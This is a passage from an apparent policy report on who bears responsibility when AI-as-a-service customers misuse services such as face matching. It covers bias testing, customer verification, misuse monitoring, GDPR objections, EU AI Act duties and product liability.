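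The two positions are compatible if the provider assesses only what it can know. It can test its model on different groups of people, publish the results and list the uses it has not tested, but it cannot judge the risks at the shop's door. Lewicki and colleagues add that if the list of caveats becomes overwhelming, the provider should consider not building the service.

### How a general service fails in a particular setting

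Lewicki and colleagues' test of four age-estimation services shows why overall accuracy figures are not enough. When the researchers grouped the photographs by race alone, Amazon and Face++ had similar average errors of about seven to nine years. The two services differed sharply when the researchers also grouped the photographs by age.

For children under 15, Amazon's average error was between 1 and 5 years, depending on the racial group. Face++ was off by about 3 years for Asian children but by 11 to 14 years for Black, Indian and white children. For people aged 65 and over, Face++ was more accurate, with errors of 7 to 10 years compared with 16 to 22 for Amazon. A shop would have done better with Amazon to stop children buying alcohol, but with Face++ to offer pensioners a discount.

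The researchers also tested Microsoft's Azure AutoML, which trains many candidate models on a customer's data and recommends the one that predicts best. They compared the recommended model with the candidate whose rate of favourable predictions differed least between groups, using three public datasets that included German credit records and American data on reoffending. The recommended model was often more biased on this measure, by up to 12% between men and women in the credit data, though fairer candidates were only slightly less accurate.

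The Azure example shows that customers depend on choices the provider has made for them. Google's equivalent service at the time gave customers only the recommended model, so they could not pick a fairer one. The example does not prove that Azure recommended the wrong models, because equal rates of favourable predictions are not the right test of fairness for every use.

The method is still useful, however much the face services have changed since, because the researchers tested them from outside, much as a customer could. A supermarket chain could afford to do the same with pictures of its own customers, but a corner shop would have to rely on the provider's figures. This is a good reason to require providers to publish error rates for different groups and to warn customers when an update changes those rates.

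### Checking who customers are

Banks have to find out who their customers are and what they intend to use an account for. Cobbe and colleagues suggest similar checks for AI services, citing Cobbe and Singh's 2021 article. For example, before giving the shop access to face matching, the provider could ask for the shop's registered name, the camera's location and the reasons for barring people.

The shop could lie about its plans or change them later. The customer might be a software company that resells the service to hundreds of shops, and Cobbe and colleagues accept that such checks reveal only one or two steps of the chain. The checks would also slow down a business that attracts customers by letting them start within minutes. For a translation service, they would be a burden with little benefit, so it makes sense to limit them to services with an obvious potential for harm.

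Even a false answer about intended use has some value, because the provider can compare it with what the shop actually does and has a reason to close the account if the two differ. If the provider has verified the shop's name, an injured person also has someone to sue.

*Balancing Safety and Privacy* (de Mello Barreto, 2025) considers US bank regulation as a model for monitoring AI. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 required banks to record customers' identities and transactions, and to report transactions above certain thresholds. The proposal focuses on catastrophic misuse, such as building biological weapons. The comparison with banking is weaker for the shop, because a bank can see the size of a payment, but a provider can't tell from a picture sent for matching whether the list contains shoplifters or members of an ethnic group.

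### Monitoring what customers do

Javadi and colleagues proposed in 2020 that providers look for signs of misuse in how customers use a service. One component of their design collects data about requests and results, some of which the provider already records for billing. A second analyses the data and raises an alert when something deserves a closer look. Their five example signs for face and object recognition would apply to the shop as follows.

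| Sign | What it might indicate | Would the shop trigger it? |
|---|---|---|
| A high rate of face requests | Surveillance of a population | Possibly, on a busy Saturday |
| Many faces in one image | Surveillance of a population | Unlikely at a narrow door |
| Many different faces over time | Surveillance of a population | Yes, through ordinary trade |
| Many attempts to identify the same people | A threat to those people's privacy | Partly, since the list stays the same but the pictures all come from one place |
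| Objects on a watchlist, such as placards | A controversial use, such as screening protesters | Only if the camera faces a demonstration |

The signs measure the scale of surveillance better than its legality. A shop with a lawful list and a shop with a discriminatory one would produce much the same results, so to tell them apart the provider would have to look at the photographs on the list or ask how the shop chose them.

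Providers could also look for unusual behaviour without deciding in advance what misuse looks like. The shop might suddenly send ten times as many pictures, or use the service very differently from other shops. In *Monitoring AI Services for Misuse*, a 2021 follow-up, Javadi, Norval and colleagues grouped similar facial measurements to estimate how many different people a customer was analysing, and grouped customers by their patterns of use to find outliers. They described the face-counting method as promising. But looking for outliers works only if most customers behave properly. If discriminatory lists were common among shops, a shop with one would look normal.

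At least one large provider has since made monitoring part of its operations. According to Anthropic's *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, an undated page from 2024 or earlier, the company tracks customers who break its rules, acts automatically when certain thresholds are reached, and has staff review difficult cases and audit the automated systems. This is the company's own account, so it is better evidence that monitoring is feasible than that it works well. Monitoring is also easier for a language-model provider in one respect, because the wording of a request for help with fraud may reveal its purpose.

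### Objections to monitoring

Javadi and colleagues identified a serious data protection problem with monitoring customers. A provider that does this decides why and how, so it is probably a controller for any personal data it uses. Some of that data may fall into the GDPR's special categories, which include health data, ethnic origin and biometric data that identifies someone. Javadi and colleagues thought explicit consent was probably the only available ground for processing such data. But the provider cannot tell which pictures contain it without processing them, and has no obvious way to find the people in them and ask for their consent.

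This objection applies more to some kinds of monitoring than to others. Javadi and colleagues say that general figures, such as rates of use, are unlikely to be personal data. But estimating how many different people have passed the camera means comparing their facial measurements. The methods that raise the fewest legal problems therefore also provide the least information.

Legislation could give providers a legal ground for processing special-category data when they monitor for misuse. The GDPR allows the use of such data for a substantial public interest if a law authorises it and includes safeguards, and Javadi and colleagues suggested that a statutory duty to monitor might meet this condition. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added Article 4a to the AI Act, which allows companies to process special-category data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.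 They must protect the data, keep it from other parties and delete it once they have corrected the bias. Article 4a does not cover monitoring for misuse, but a similar provision could.

Customers such as hospitals and law firms may also object to a provider examining what they send. De Mello Barreto suggests limiting automated scans to specific dangers, deleting the data after a fixed period, forbidding its use for other purposes and having an independent board review the system. These safeguards would address much of the objection. A determined wrongdoer could still move to another provider, so de Mello Barreto also sees a need for central reporting. But sharing reports between companies would make a mistaken accusation more damaging.

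A pattern of use can only suggest misuse, so providers are likely to make mistakes. After an alert, a provider should therefore ask the customer about the activity before closing the account. The shop in the table may have a good explanation, and losing the service without warning could disrupt its business.

Lewicki and colleagues ask whether private companies should decide which uses of AI are acceptable. Some already do. Javadi and colleagues noted that Microsoft had refused to supply face recognition to police, and that Google had declined to offer it as a service. It would be better for legislation to define the forbidden uses and give customers a way to challenge a provider's decision. Lewicki and colleagues similarly suggest that regulation should set the limits and define what regulators, industry and civil society should do.

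Together, the objections support a limited duty. Providers of high-risk services such as face matching could reasonably be required to verify customers, record their stated purposes and monitor general patterns of use. They should examine the pictures themselves only where a law authorises it and sets safeguards.

### How the AI Act divides the work

The EU's AI Act distinguishes providers, which develop a system or put it on the market, from deployers, which use it. Most of the Act's duties concern high-risk systems, including those that identify people at a distance. If a company sells its face recognition service to a shop for watching doors, the company is the provider under the Act and the shop is the deployer. The company must use suitable training data, achieve appropriate accuracy and consider foreseeable misuse. The shop must follow the instructions and have two competent people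 confirm a match before acting on it. These duties match what each company actually controls fairly closely.

It works less well when a customer uses a general service for something the seller did not intend. According to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, Article 25 gives the duties of an AI Act provider to a customer that turns someone else's system to a high-risk use. Cobbe and colleagues criticised this rule in the draft Act because the customer would become responsible for training and testing that it had not done and could not change, while the company that had done them would have no obligations. They feared that customers would just pretend to comply.

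The final Act partly addresses this criticism. The original company must cooperate with the customer and provide the information and technical access the customer reasonably needs. The 2026 amendment makes this duty more specific by listing technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. Article 25 also requires a written agreement between the AI Act provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its parts. The amendment added an express mention of AI models to that article.

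But the original company has no duty to cooperate if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in its standard terms might be enough. A customer that did so anyway would have all the duties of an AI Act provider, but no right under that rule to the information needed to fulfil them. This is fair if the company enforces its restriction, but much less so if it knows that customers ignore the restriction and keeps charging them.

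Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models, such as large language models, to give companies that build on these models enough information to understand their capabilities and limits. This helps a company building a help desk on a language model, whether or not the help desk is high-risk, but not the shop, because a model that only analyses faces is not general-purpose.

Article 53 has applied since August 2025, but the main duties for high-risk systems have not yet taken effect. The amendment postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as face identification, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. One reason was the lack of technical standards. Only one of the planned standards for high-risk systems had appeared by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated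 that month.

Systems already on the market when the duties take effect need not meet them until their design changes significantly. A face service launched before December 2027 could remain exempt for years. The exemption also gives the provider a reason to delay a major improvement, since the full set of duties would then apply.

The Act's closest equivalent to a general misuse duty is an amendment that took effect on 2 December 2026. It bans AI systems that produce sexual images of children, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers systems designed for other purposes if they can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images and lack reasonable safeguards. The provider must account for foreseeable misuse and correct misuse that it observes or that others report. A customer breaks the ban only if it uses the system to make such images.

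In the amendment's preamble, the European Union lists detecting abuse and restricting use among the possible safeguards. It adds that companies that keep control of a system, for instance through a web interface, might also track and report misuse while fully complying with data protection law. AIaaS providers keep this kind of control. The rule therefore bases duties on control over access as well as over the model's design, though only for these two kinds of material.

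### Who pays for the damage

The AI Act relies mainly on regulators and fines. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive covers compensation for injury and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A claimant has to prove that a product was defective and caused damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

The directive treats software, including cloud software, as a product. It also covers the makers of defective components. If a company builds a provider's model into a medical device and a fault in the model injures a patient, the patient can claim from both companies. The patient could never have inspected the model, but a court can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

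The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some damage to property and data. A breach of privacy or discrimination does not by itself support a claim. If the guard injures a visitor after a false match, the visitor might have a claim, but a visitor who is only turned away and embarrassed would not.

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people bring fault-based claims, which can cover other kinds of harm. It would have given claimants access to evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, let courts presume that a company's fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 after concluding that agreement was unlikely. Claims that fall outside product liability and data protection law therefore depend mainly on national rules, and claimants may have to prove what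 happened inside a provider's system.

### When the shop's system causes harm

Suppose the face model mistakes older visitors for barred people much more often than it does younger visitors. Once the AI Act's high-risk duties apply, a regulator could act against the provider. If the matching broke the GDPR, a visitor wrongly turned away could seek compensation from the shop, but would have a much narrower claim against a provider that is only a processor. The shop could try to recover its loss from the provider, but Cobbe and colleagues note that providers disclaim responsibility in their contracts. Unless the visitor suffered an injury, a small shop could end up paying for a fault it could not correct.

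The result is different if the model works well but the shop uses it for the wrong task. Suppose the provider sells the model for sorting family photographs and forbids high-risk uses, but the shop connects it to the camera anyway. The shop is then the controller under the GDPR and takes on the duties of an AI Act provider. If someone is injured, the shop may also count as the manufacturer of its own system. The model's provider would be liable for the injury only if its component was defective, which depends partly on what uses the provider could reasonably foresee. No general rule requires the provider to check whether customers respect the restriction.

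Finally, suppose the shop deliberately uses an accurate service to keep out people of one ethnic group. The GDPR and discrimination law apply to the shop. An AI Act ban in force since February 2025 would also apply if the service sorted visitors by inferred race, but it might not apply if the service used a list of individually chosen faces. A provider acting as a processor must tell the shop if it believes an instruction breaks data protection law, but this helps little when the shop already knows. Product liability does not cover the exclusion itself. The AI Act will require the provider to consider foreseeable misuse when it designs a high-risk service, but neither the Act nor the GDPR expressly requires it to ask how this shop chose the people on its list.
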